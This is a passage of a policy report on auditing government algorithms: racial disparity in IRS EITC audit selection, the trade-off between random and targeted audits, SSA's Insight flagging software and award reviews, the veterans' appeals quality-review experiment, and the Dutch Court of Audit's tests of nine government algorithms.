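Elzayn and colleagues first compared audit rates for Black and other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. The random audits showed how common each level of underreporting was in each group, and the ordinary audits showed which levels the IRS was catching. Black claimants tended to have underreported more, but at every level of underreporting, the IRS audited them at a higher rate than other claimants.

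The researchers next treated the randomly audited EITC returns as a small population for which they knew the right answers. They simulated different ways of choosing 1.45% of these returns for audit, the IRS's actual audit rate for EITC claimants.

| How the returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreported tax per chosen return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The IRS's actual selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not given |
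| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest true overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

The simulation chose Black claimants less often than others when it was set to find all underreported tax. When it was set to find only overclaimed credits, which is the stated purpose of the Dependent Database, it chose them more often, by a margin close to that in the real audits. Black claimants more often listed a child who did not meet the rules. The largest amounts of underreported tax mostly came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

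The choice of target explains much of the gap, but prediction errors probably add to it. Selecting audits with perfect information about who had overclaimed credits would produce a gap of 1.08 percentage points, while selecting them by prediction produced a gap of 1.75 points. One likely reason for the difference is that birth records more often lack the father's details for children claimed by Black taxpayers, so the software has less evidence that these claims are valid.

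The IRS has a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits. Auditing a simple EITC return by mail costs about $23, while auditing one with substantial business income costs about $370. Searching for all underreporting instead would raise the cost of EITC audits nearly tenfold. But in the simulation, each audit would find about $4,200 more, far above the extra cost. The IRS could not collect all of that money. It would also need more experienced examiners, so it might have to audit fewer people in the short term.

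The study has several limits. The researchers estimated race throughout, and 27% of taxpayers lacked a usable first name, surname or location. North Carolina voters may not resemble taxpayers elsewhere, although records from six other states gave similar results. IRS secrecy rules prevented the researchers from describing the real selection model in detail, so outsiders can't check how closely the simulation matches it. The study covers only audit selection, so it doesn't show whether the IRS treated people equally once an audit began.

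Random audits also find only the errors that examiners notice. According to GAO, adjusting for missed errors nearly doubles the IRS's estimate of the tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion. Elzayn and colleagues expect missed errors to matter little for EITC claimants because the known inaccuracies are mostly in the returns of the very rich. If examiners miss hidden business income more often than ineligible children, the random audits would understate what the mostly non-Black group of large underreporters owed, and non-compliance would explain even less of the gap.

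### Why complaints and risk flags could not reveal it

A single decision record can't reveal an unfair racial disparity in audits, because it contains no comparison with other people. A Black father whose refund the IRS is holding can see the letter about his own return, but not the returns that the software passed over. Even if he knew 100 Black claimants and 100 others, he could expect about three audits in the first group and one in the second, which nobody would recognise as a pattern. He may also have claimed a child wrongly. In that case his complaint would fail, and anyone who opened his file would find that the software had correctly flagged an error.

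The IRS's own measure of success could not reveal the gap either. The agency mainly judged the Dependent Database by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that end without a change to the return. GAO found that the IRS counted audits of people who did not reply as successful, because it had refused their claims. Between 25% and 36% of the program's audits ended this way from 2017 to 2022. A program that selected more people who don't reply would therefore look more accurate, and IRS research found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. IRS officials answered that earlier research had not found many eligible people among those who did not reply, and that the problem overstated non-compliance about equally for Black taxpayers and others. Even a correct no-change rate would describe only audited returns.

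Researchers and journalists had already reported in 2019 that EITC audits were concentrated in parts of the South with large Black populations. In 2021 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, also found differences between states. It noted that IRS filters had found more signs of non-compliance in the states with the most audits. But this couldn't justify the audits, because the accuracy of the filters was itself in doubt.

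The race estimates and the full set of returns showed the gap in audit rates, but researchers needed the random audits to rule out the innocent explanation for it.

### What a random audit costs and what it buys

Random audits take examiners' time away from returns with high scores, which are more likely to contain errors. But random audits also let the agency learn about returns it would otherwise ignore, provided it knows how likely each one was to be selected.

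Suppose an agency has 1,000 returns and can audit 100. It audits the 50 with the highest scores, then draws 50 at random from the remaining 950. Each of those 950 has a 1 in 19 chance of being drawn.

| | Returns audited | Errors found | Returns that each one represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 50 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Random draw from the rest | 50 | 5 | 19 | 95 |
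| Total | 100 | 45 | | 135 |

The examiners found errors in 45% of the returns they reviewed, but the estimate for all 1,000 returns is 13.5%. This estimate uses inverse-probability weighting, which counts each error as 1/*p* errors, where *p* is the probability that the agency would select that return, and adds up the results. The method is unbiased because an erroneous return is selected with probability *p*, so on average it adds one error to the total.

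The same weights allow a comparison between groups. Suppose group A filed 200 of the returns and group B filed 800, and 30 of the 50 highest scores belong to group A. The software has selected 15% of group A and 2.5% of group B. Examiners find errors in 24 of group A's 30 high-scoring returns and in one of its nine randomly drawn returns, which makes an estimated 24 + 19 = 43 errors, or 21.5% of the group. They find 16 errors among group B's high-scoring returns and four among its randomly drawn returns, which makes an estimated 16 + 76 = 92 errors, or 11.5%. Group A has nearly twice the error rate but six times the chance of selection by score. The estimate is rough, because one more error among the nine random returns would raise group A's rate to 31%.

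If half of the next 50 returns by score contained errors, auditing those instead of returns drawn at random would have found 25 errors rather than five. The agency therefore found 20 fewer errors by using the random draw. But if it had audited only the 100 highest-scoring returns, the other 900 would have had no chance of selection, and no weighting could have recovered information about them.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) measured this trade-off in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a study with the IRS. They used random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a test population. Each year a program chose 600 returns out of more than 10,000, received the results after a delay, and estimated the average underreported tax for the whole population. They repeated the exercise 20 times.

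| Method of selection | Tax found over nine years | Average bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Mostly highest amounts, with a 10% random share | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Random within risk bands, with more from high-risk bands | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
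| Fully random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Fully random selection found less than a third as much tax as selection by score, and more than half of its audits were of people who owed little or nothing. But selecting a small share of audits at random reduced revenue by only about 5%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The first two methods used a model to predict the results for returns that nobody had audited, which biased their estimates. The third method, which Henderson and colleagues designed, gives every return a known chance of selection, so inverse-probability weighting can produce an estimate that is right on average. In a single run, though, the estimate could easily be 30% too high or too low.

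Random audits probably cost more in practice than in the simulation. The simulated program audited about 6% of its population, whereas the IRS audits about 0.5% of returns. Auditing the highest-scoring returns in a population of 148 million should yield more per audit than auditing those in a sample of 10,000, so the IRS would give up more revenue each time it replaced one of those audits with a random one.

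### What the IRS changed

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner acknowledged the racial disparity, which the agency's researchers had confirmed. According to the Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS identified missing data on parents as one cause and made significant progress in filling the gaps. But many fathers' details are still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white fathers.

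The IRS also cut the number of EITC audits. According to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), the division that conducts most of them started 183,607 in the 2023 fiscal year and 86,521 in 2024, a fall of 53%. Its other audits rose from 64,526 to 160,107, so its total hardly changed. The cut spared many low-income families an audit, but if it halved the audit rate for Black and other claimants alike, the ratio between the two rates stayed the same.

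A new scoring model replaced the old one in 2024. GAO had found that the old model could give a lower risk score to a return that broke all the same rules as another return and more. Some risk scores elsewhere in the Dependent Database differed by sex and dated from 2001. The new model uses modern machine learning. In a pilot, it chose largely different returns and had a lower no-change rate. But many of its audits also ended because the taxpayer had not replied or had sent too little evidence, so GAO warned that the new model might still be biased. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including one to calculate the no-change rate without these cases.

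The IRS is testing two more machine-learning models. One would replace the existing rules for choosing EITC returns to audit, and the other looks for false business expenses, in line with the results of Elzayn and colleagues. But TIGTA found in May 2025 that the IRS had set no goals for reducing the disparity and had not decided how to use the results. The IRS agreed to check the demographics of audit selection every year. Its stated aim is for taxpayers with similar levels of non-compliance to face a similar risk of audit. TIGTA objected that it was unclear how the IRS would measure non-compliance by race.

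Random audits are the best source for that measurement, and the IRS has cut them sharply. GAO's *Tax Gap*, from June 2024, shows that the sample fell from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, and officials expect it to stay at 4,000. The sample used to include more than 2,500 EITC returns a year but now includes fewer than 500. At that rate, the IRS would need more than 25 years to audit as many EITC returns as it once did in five.

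The method of selection has changed too. For tax year 2021, AI models helped sort all returns into groups, from which the IRS drew 1,500 at random. It chose another 2,500 because they were likely to produce a large tax change. These 2,500 may reveal more about evasion by the rich, but they cannot replace random returns in an estimate unless the IRS knows each one's probability of selection. The IRS is exploring ways to add data from ordinary audits, which raises the same difficulty because returns below the Dependent Database's cut-off have no chance of being selected by it.

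GAO also found that the IRS had abandoned its traditional sampling method after tax year 2019 without fully documenting the new one or planning how to evaluate it. Officials said they still considered the new method a pilot and wanted to see the 2019 results first. In another pilot, two teams independently reviewed the returns of people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different problems, so the findings of a random audit depend partly on who reviews the return.

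A second report in May 2025, TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), called for better evaluation of the AI models that choose returns. The IRS has fewer people to do this work, even as its use of AI grows. Its workforce has fallen by 25%, according to TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025). The IRS listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022, and was still developing 77 of them, according to Nexairi Mentis' *What is the IRS using AI for in 2026?*, a secondhand summary of a March 2026 GAO report.

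## Software flags and random review: disability and veterans' appeals in the United States

Two American benefit bodies have reviewed decisions on a large scale, all of them written by people rather than software. The Social Security Administration (SSA) uses software to look for errors in disability benefit decisions. For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals had lawyers read a random share of its judges' drafts. Both programmes are useful to agencies with automated systems because auditors and researchers measured some of the results.

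State agency officials make the first decision on a disability claim. Applicants they refuse can ask for reconsideration, then a hearing before one of the Social Security Administration's (SSA) roughly 1,500 administrative law judges, then a review by SSA's Appeals Council. After that, they can go to a federal court. A successful claim is worth about $270,000 in lifetime benefits, plus health insurance, according to Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*.

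### How Insight checks a decision

Staff in the Appeals Council's office developed Insight, a program that extracts the findings and reasoning from judges' decisions and adds data from SSA's case system, such as the claimant's date of birth. It then uses fixed rules and machine learning to flag roughly 30 types of quality issues, including possible breaches of SSA policy and contradictions within a decision.

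Suppose a judge refuses benefits to Ms Cole, who is 56. The decision cites a rule for younger claimants, and Insight can detect this error by comparing the rule with her date of birth. The decision also states that she can stand for two hours a day but can go back to a job spent entirely on her feet, a contradiction that a consistency check could catch. The judge has also overlooked a surgeon's letter in her file. Insight uses the decision and the case data, not the medical evidence, so it would not flag a consistent decision that ignored the letter.

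In the hearing offices, staff who draft decisions for the judges run Insight on their drafts and can correct them before the judges issue them. At the Appeals Council, analysts run it on decisions that judges have already issued. Each flag links to the relevant policy. The analyst checks whether the flag is right and recommends that an appeals judge or officer leave the decision alone, change it, or remand it (send it back to the hearing judge). Insight doesn't suggest a remedy, and staff see an on-screen reminder to treat its flags only as a starting point.

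SSA's program could locate findings fairly easily because the agency tests every adult claim in the same five steps and its templates put the findings in a fixed order. An agency whose officials write free-form decisions would have a harder time building such a program.

### What the Inspector General found

SSA's internal auditor, the Office of the Inspector General, examined the program in *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). Its best evidence came from the Appeals Council's office, which studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months in which every analyst could use Insight. Analysts who used it recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6% of the users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5% of the other analysts' cases. Users also finished their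 cases 4.7 days sooner on average.

These differences are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use Insight and did so in only 55–60% of cases. Careful analysts may have adopted it sooner, or analysts may have opened it for the cases where it seemed likely to help. SSA could have settled whether Insight caused the differences by turning it on for a random half of cases.

Another SSA study examined two of the flags and found that more than 86% of the alerts were correct. This figure is the program's precision, which doesn't show how many errors the program missed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 decisions contain an error, and the software flags 100 decisions, 86 of them correctly. Its precision is 86%, but it has found only 43% of the faulty decisions, and an analyst who opens only flagged decisions would never see the other 114.

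The Inspector General also surveyed 633 employees with access to Insight, of whom 302 answered and 274 had used it. Four in five users thought the flags were accurate, and 74% found them useful. But 71 users wrote that the flags needed improvement or the information was wrong. One user said Insight had not identified several legal errors in a decision. Another said it had flagged problems that the user had missed, and a third said it had flagged an error where the decision followed the office's own advice.

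The missed legal errors are to be expected, since the program checks for only about 30 issues. It can check every decision consistently for those issues, but it will miss any error that isn't on its list, however common. Developers can add an error once they know about it, so they need another way to find out. Users could report missed errors through the program, but SSA described the amount of feedback as "fairly minimal".

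A flag can also be wrong. Experts in the Appeals Council's office had compiled the policy links and other teams there had checked them, but SSA's policy office had never reviewed the flags. If the experts had misread a policy, Insight would have repeated their reading in every decision it checked, much as Australian reviewers repeated their agency's reading of the law.

There was less evidence that Insight helped in the hearing offices, where SSA had hoped that better drafts would lead to fewer remands. SSA counted how often staff ran Insight there (6,636 times between April and August 2018) and which flags came up most, but it did not compare the decisions of users and non-users or track remands. The Inspector General therefore could not tell whether the program had helped, though SSA had spent over $3.4 million on it by then. SSA replied that it could not guarantee fewer remands because,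 as it correctly noted, many factors affect them. A comparison group would have helped separate Insight's effect from those other factors.

SSA agreed to develop better measures, consider requiring appeals analysts to use Insight, and have the policy office review the flags. Three years later, Glaze and colleagues, though enthusiastic about the program, still described formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and remands as limited.

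### Which awards SSA checks before it pays

At the time of the audit, SSA required decision writers to use Insight for decisions that fully granted a claim but not for denials, though it planned to extend the requirement. SSA has other checks that also focus on awards, and it does them before paying any money.

By law, the Social Security Administration (SSA) must review at least half of the disability awards made by state officials. It uses machine learning to help choose them, and its inventory of AI uses (2024) lists models that flag the decisions most likely to be wrong for a quality check. SSA has also reviewed awards made by its own judges, but it selected these at random. The table compares the two kinds of review, with figures from SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* and the SSA Office of the Inspector General's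 *Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable Hearing Decisions* (2017).

| | State officials' awards, 2024 | Judges' awards, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Mainly by risk, at least half of all awards | Random, at least 350 from each region |
| Awards reviewed | 354,496 (51%) | 26,177 (1.4%) |
| Sent back or set aside for further review | 4.1% | About 20% |
| Became refusals | 1.6%, or 0.9% after appeals | About 5% (2011 cases only) |
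| Estimated saving per dollar spent | $12 | $4–5 (2011 cases only) |

The years are fiscal years. The two columns don't show whether judges make more mistakes than state officials, because judges decide harder cases and the reviewers may apply different standards.

The random reviews cover far fewer awards, but they can be used to draw conclusions about the awards that weren't reviewed. If 5% of the reviewed awards from 2011 became refusals, the same share of all 446,000 awards that year would be about 22,000. This is a rough estimate, since SSA left out some kinds of cases and drew similar numbers from large and small regions. The 1.6% for state officials can't be projected this way because, if the models work, the awards that SSA did not check have a lower error rate than the ones it did.

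In 2017, the Inspector General recommended that SSA consider reviewing more of the judges' awards and focusing on those most likely to end in a refusal, and SSA agreed. Targeting would probably save more per review, but if it replaced random selection, SSA would lose its estimate of the overall error rate. The IRS faces the same trade-off with its tax audits.

Review also delays decisions for claimants. Reviewers set aside 809 awards made by judges in 2011, but only 190 of these cases ended in a refusal or dismissal. The other claimants waited for a decision that did not go against them. In cases sent back to a judge, the average time to a final decision rose from 342 days in 2011 to 483 in 2014. SSA eases the effect of the delay by starting interim payments after 110 days.

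Finding an error did not always stop the payment. In nine of the 190 cases, SSA kept paying because a message from one office to another had not led to action. In one case, SSA paid a man and his dependant more than $90,200 over five years, most of it after a judge had refused his claim in February 2012. Reviewers had selected the case and recognised the problem, but the payments continued until an auditor asked about them.

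### The rules for review without an appeal

The Social Security Administration's (SSA) Appeals Council can review a judge's decision even if nobody appeals. SSA's regulation, *Appeals Council initiates review*, gives the council 60 days from the decision to act. SSA may find cases by random sampling or by "selective sampling", which picks cases with issues or patterns of facts that make an error more likely. The office that pays the benefit can also refer a decision that clearly conflicts with the law, is unclear, or contains a clerical error that affects the outcome.

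SSA may use both kinds of sampling for refusals, dismissals and awards, but it may not choose cases based on who decided them or which office they came from. The Inspector General attributes this limit to the legal protection of judges' independence. Without this limit, an agency could pressure a judge who grants many claims by reviewing all of that judge's decisions. The limit also means that SSA can't sample a particular judge's decisions more heavily before payment, even when it has good reason to suspect a problem with them.

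An agency that automates decisions would have no reason to accept that restriction for its software. If version 14 of a program produces odd results, reviewers should be able to draw extra cases from that version.

Under the regulation, when SSA refers a random case without examining it first, the referral identifies it only as a random case, so the reader starts with no hint about what may be wrong. For a case from a selective sample, SSA may attach a statement naming the issue that led to its selection. The statement saves time, but a reader who finds the named issue may stop there and miss another one.

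### What happens to wrongful refusals

SSA sensibly concentrates its own reviews on awards because people paid by mistake don't appeal. It relies on appeals to reveal wrongful refusals.

Review that relies on appeals works only as well as the appeal system does. In January 2019, the average wait for a hearing was 532 days. Nearly 110,000 applicants died between 2008 and 2019 while waiting for a final decision on their appeals, according to federal figures cited by Glaze and colleagues. For applicants who don't appeal, a wrongful refusal is final unless the Social Security Administration happens to select it for review.

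SSA does look for some of these errors. Its 2024 inventory includes a "Targeted Denial Review" model, which uses machine learning to select denials for a quality check. The Appeals Council's office once built a model to estimate which waiting claimants were likely to win, so that staff could decide their cases sooner. The office withheld the estimates from the people deciding the cases to avoid influencing them. The model predicted too many awards, but officials still found it useful for moving strong cases up the queue.

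The annual report to Congress covers only awards and decisions to continue benefits, so it doesn't show how many refusals SSA rereads or overturns. Its main measure of success is the money saved. SSA estimates the 2024 reviews will save $919 million over the claimants' lifetimes at a cost of $74 million. On that measure, correcting a wrongful refusal would count as a loss. Congress requires the reviews and the report, so SSA did not choose the measure freely, but managers judged by it have little reason to reread refusals. An official who knows colleagues will check half of all awards may also find it safer to refuse a doubtful claim.

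The checks can themselves create wrongful refusals. Reviewers turned an estimated 5,707 state awards from 2024 into refusals. SSA expects about 3,140 to remain refusals after all appeals, so about 45% of these people would win their benefits back, but only by appealing. Some of them may win because their health worsened or they produced new evidence, so the reviewers were not necessarily wrong each time.

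### What counts as an error

An error rate depends on what counts as an error. In the same annual report, SSA tells Congress both that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of the favourable decisions they checked in its main disability insurance programme and that they sent back more than 4% of those decisions as deficient. The 98.3% matches the share of decisions whose outcome did not change. If every decision sent back is counted as deficient, the share with no deficiency is 95.6%.

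Both figures are reasonable, but they measure different things. The higher one shows how often the right person receives the money, and the lower one shows how often officials do the work properly. An official who fails to obtain a medical report may still reach the right result, but the same omission could lead to a wrong result in another case.

The Appeals Council has also focused on outcomes. Under a 2006 version of its manual (Social Security Administration, 2006), the Council would generally not step in over an error that left the judge's conclusion unchanged, unless the error might affect the person's later entitlement.

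Error rates can depend heavily on the standard reviewers apply. The SSA Office of the Inspector General examined 275 awards from a group of 44 judges and found quality issues in 216. It then sent those 216 to the division that reviews judges' awards before payment. The division said it would have let 88 through, sent 108 back to the judge, and changed or corrected the other 20. The two groups of trained reviewers therefore disagreed about roughly two in five of the questionable awards. If an agency reports an error rate without defining an error, the public can't tell which standard was used.

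### The experiment at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes between veterans and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). A veteran who loses can appeal to a federal court, the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The Board set up a quality review programme to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of decisions the court sent back. A team of full-time lawyers read a randomly selected 5–10% of the judges' drafts. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memorandum so that the judge could correct the draft before issuing it.

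The random selection was part of the agency's routine, but it divided cases as a researcher would, creating a natural experiment. The reviewed drafts and the others differed only by chance, so any later difference in appeals or remands should be due to the review. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used this experiment in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* to study nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Co-author David Ames had been chief of the Board's quality review office.

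Ho and colleagues found that quality review had no appreciable effect on appeals or on how often the court overturned the Board. With so many cases, even a small effect would have been visible. If the lawyers read 5% of the drafts, or about 30,000, the margin of error for a difference in appeal rates is at most about 0.6 percentage points.

The researchers attribute this to the lawyers applying a more lenient standard than the court. Suppose a judge refuses a veteran's claim without explaining why she gave no weight to his doctor's opinion. A reviewer who asks only whether the result is clearly wrong will pass the draft, but a court that expects the judge to give reasons will send the case back. The reviewer has read the right file and noticed the missing explanation, but the standard does not count it as an error. Reader sensitivity to this kind of fault is therefore close to zero, and reading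 more drafts would hardly help.

The lenient standard produced a high score. Medical Xpress' *New research finds flaws in veterans claims system* (2019) reported that the Board still claimed to be 94% accurate, while its output had risen to 85,000 cases in a year. If reviewers found an error in only 6% of drafts, the other 94% went out as the judges had written them, including any faults that the court would later object to. Ames called the accuracy rate "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems". A stricter standard would have corrected more drafts but lowered the published score, so the programme's two aims conflicted. Ho and Marcus argue in an opinion article, *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, that the programme therefore gave the Board no incentive to improve.

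The Board had some reasons to be lenient. Objecting to every debatable point would have slowed the Board, which had a large backlog, and the judges were responsible for their own decisions. The researchers' companion article, *Due process and mass adjudication*, describes how three federal agencies struggled for years to balance the quantity of decisions against their quality. The court also sees only the cases that veterans choose to appeal, so its remand rate exaggerates how often the Board is wrong overall. These points justify some gap between the two standards, but they don't justify presenting the score as a measure of legal accuracy.

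The experiment may have missed a benefit that reached both groups, because a simple comparison between them would not show it. A judge who received a memorandum could have avoided the same mistake in all later cases, reviewed or not. But if the memoranda rarely mentioned the faults that led to remands, judges had little chance to learn to avoid them.

The Board has since changed its checks. According to a later GAO review, it now examines a monthly random sample for certain types of error and monitors how the court rules on its decisions. The court's rulings give the Board an outside standard that it can't relax, but the Board still defines the errors for its own sample. GAO also found that the Board had not fully assessed why common errors happen.

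### Software that reads the case file

Insight analyzes what a judge has written, but agencies now also want software to help with the evidence, which can include many pages of medical records. A reliable program might find the surgeon's letter that Ms Cole's judge overlooked. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, SSA has federal money to improve several systems, including IMAGEN, a tool that analyzes medical language.

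VA is also turning to AI at the first stage of its claims process, before any case reaches the Board. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* covers a July 2026 hearing. VA had 600,000 pending claims, 80% of them waiting for evidence. Its acting deputy chief information officer, Robert Orifici, said AI could help staff decide faster and better, and that a trained employee decides every disability claim.

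Nikki Budzinski, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, answered that the tools often produce incorrect information and that examiners feel like unpaid software testers. She also said that VA had cut 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. She has a political interest in criticising the department, and she passed on complaints rather than data on how often the tools err. But staff cuts weaken Orifici's defence, because an examiner with more claims to decide has less time to check a summary against the records.

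In April 2026, VA's inspector general found that about 8,000 automated decisions or letters from VA's pension service left out findings in the claimant's favour and summarised the evidence incompletely. A claimant would have difficulty noticing this, since a letter gives no sign of what is missing. Calculating an error rate would require the total number of letters. The finding also concerns automation in general, so it provides little evidence of how often language models make such mistakes.

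In FedScoop's account of the hearing, neither VA's officials nor its critics gave an error rate for the new tools. Sterling Thomas, GAO's chief scientist, said that VA first needed reliable "ground-truth data", meaning cases for which it already knows the right answer. SSA gives no error rates on its AI page either. The page, now called *Super intelligence at Social Security*, links to a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory of uses. In August 2026, SSA asked the public to comment on the strategy by 28 September (Social Security Administration, *Request for Information (RFI)*, 2026).

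Instead of checking only a list of 30 issues, a language model could look for anything in the file that conflicts with the decision. It might find faults that nobody had thought to list, but it could also invent a conflict or leave out a record that mattered. To measure how often it makes these errors, an agency could have experienced staff read a few hundred randomly chosen complete files without seeing the model's output, then compare the two sets of findings. The staff would need to apply the standard that the courts use. Otherwise the agency could still lose the same cases on appeal, even if the model agreed with the staff 94% of the time.

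## Formal audits: government algorithms in the Netherlands and a hiring-tool law in New York City

A formal auditor can demand records that claimants and journalists never see, judge them against stated criteria, and publish a report that the audited body has to answer. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government for parliament, tested nine government algorithms this way and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. It examined how agencies managed their software and did not report reading individual decisions. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how New York City enforced a law on automated hiring tools. Its auditors rechecked 32 companies that the city had already reviewed and found at least 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one.

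### How the Dutch court chose nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit first had to write its own criteria, because the government had no common set of basic requirements for algorithms. Auditors in other countries had few guidelines either, according to *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in a journal for public auditors. The court drew on existing laws and technical standards, consulted government organisations, and set out the resulting criteria in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The fullest account of the audit that followed is *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), published under the court's Dutch name, Algemene Rekenkamer.

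The court looked for algorithms that strongly affect people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be using badly. It also wanted a mix of policy areas and of simple and complex technology. Because it selected for high risk, the six failures don't mean that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail, and the court warned against drawing general conclusions.

Every algorithm also had to be in use. This excluded a risk model that the court had initially selected. The benefits department had used the model from April 2013 to July 2020 to choose applications for manual checks, and the Dutch data protection authority had found its use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Although auditing only systems in use can prevent future harm, it can't establish how a discontinued system affected people.

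| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Decision tree | Met the requirements |
| Fines collection agency | Adds names and addresses to traffic offences | Data matching | Met the requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts municipalities to welfare payments they should check | Data matching | Met the requirements |
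| Benefits department | Helps decide on rent allowance | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Helps decide on state pensions | Decision tree | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Enterprise Agency | Assesses claims for COVID-19 business support | Risk model | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Search function | Failed on several points |
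| Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Image recognition | Failed on several points |
| Police | Predicts where and when incidents are likely | Learning algorithm | Failed on several points |

Only the last two are technically complex, and neither makes decisions by itself. Four of the simpler systems automatically grant applications that meet every condition and pass the rest to an official. These four cover medical fitness to drive, rent allowance, pensions and business support.

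### Sixty-three questions

The court's framework contains 63 questions under four themes. Ethical principles such as fairness and human control run through all four.

| Theme | Questions | One of the questions, in short |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | 8 | Does the organisation monitor the algorithm regularly? |
| Model and data | 24 | Does it keep the model in line with current law? |
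| Privacy | 15 | Has it assessed the risks to personal data, where the law requires this? |
| IT controls | 16 | Does it keep logs of how the algorithm works and make them accessible? |

For each risk, the organisation explained what it had done and supplied documents to prove it. At least two auditors then rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a safeguard was ineffective, the remaining risk was high unless the context or another measure reduced it. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of the important elements.

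The organisations could comment before the court reached its verdicts, and their comments improved the report. The draft said that the Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, but the court removed the statement after the office showed that it had one.

The strict pass mark groups quite different problems together. The benefits department, the Social Insurance Bank and the Enterprise Agency failed mainly because they couldn't show that only authorized employees could access the data or change the algorithm. This doesn't mean they decided any application wrongly, but if an agency doesn't know who can change its software, a later reader can't be sure that the software applied the rules on file.

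### Traffic fines and passport photographs

The fines agency's algorithm passed the audit. It takes an offence and a number plate and looks up the name and address in the national vehicle register, which another agency runs, so that the fine goes to the right person. The fines agency had a written agreement with that agency about the quality of its service. It also regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions, and controlled who could use or change the system. The algorithm used no data that could lead to discrimination, such as nationality.

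These safeguards make misdirected fines less likely, but the court did not say how many fines still go to the wrong person. If someone sells a car and the register records the sale a week late, a fine from that week would go to the seller, even if the agreement is sound and the system works without interruption. The agency would probably learn of the error from the seller's complaint. It could estimate how often this happens by comparing a random sample of fines with the dates on which the cars changed hands.

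The Office for Identity Data had hired a supplier to build and manage its photograph checker, but the contract had no clear terms for the algorithm. The office didn't know which features of a photograph the software used and couldn't check whether it still worked properly. It also hadn't carried out a data protection assessment. The court warned that the software might reject photographs of people of a certain nationality more often than those of other people, though it didn't find that this had happened.

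The office could have investigated that without seeing inside the software. With records of accepted and rejected photographs and some information about the people in them, it could have compared rejection rates between groups. It could also have asked staff to look at a random sample of rejected photographs without telling them the photographs had been rejected. The court points out that an organisation can detect bias by analysing an algorithm's results, but its report doesn't describe either the office or the auditors testing the photograph checker this way.

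### How far the auditors read individual decisions

The court based its verdicts on documents, interviews and what its auditors observed during those interviews. It also had access to the models, most of which it could explain in outline. The description of its methods does not mention reading individual decisions. The National Audit Office's inquiry into HMRC did not examine individual claims either, but the German courts of audit reread hundreds of tax assessments.

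Reading documents can reveal problems that a sample of decisions wouldn't, such as the inadequate photograph contract or the possibility that too many employees could change a program. The court also found that organisations often didn't compare what went into a system with what came out, and assumed that everything had worked if they saw no error messages. An application that disappears during processing may leave no decision record, so a review of randomly chosen decisions would miss it. Comparing the number of applications received with the number of decisions made would reveal the loss.

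In the business support scheme, the Enterprise Agency's risk model compared each claim with information such as tax returns. It approved low-risk claims automatically, and those businesses had their money within five days. The agency used its experience to improve later versions of the model, but it hadn't analysed how its awards differed from what businesses had applied for. The Algemene Rekenkamer therefore could not establish from documents whether the agency was granting and refusing claims correctly.

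Rereading 300 random claims would have begun to answer that. It would have been especially useful for the automatic approvals, because a business that receives too much money is unlikely to complain. Refusals always involved an official, and the business could object to them.

An audit of documents can also miss shared-assumption errors. The court's question about current law addresses the right issue for a case like the unlawful payment cancellations in Australia, but the department there would probably have answered yes in good faith. The auditors would have found the fault only by comparing the software's rules with the Act themselves.

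### Replies, repairs and a second look at the police

The state secretary for digitalisation asked each department's chief information officer and its privacy specialists whether the six algorithms could stay in use during repairs.

The answers satisfied her that the risks were under control for the time being. This was weaker assurance than a second audit, because the specialists were judging systems that their own departments were responsible for. But switching a system off also has drawbacks. The court noted that the benefits department needed more people to check applications without its old risk model.

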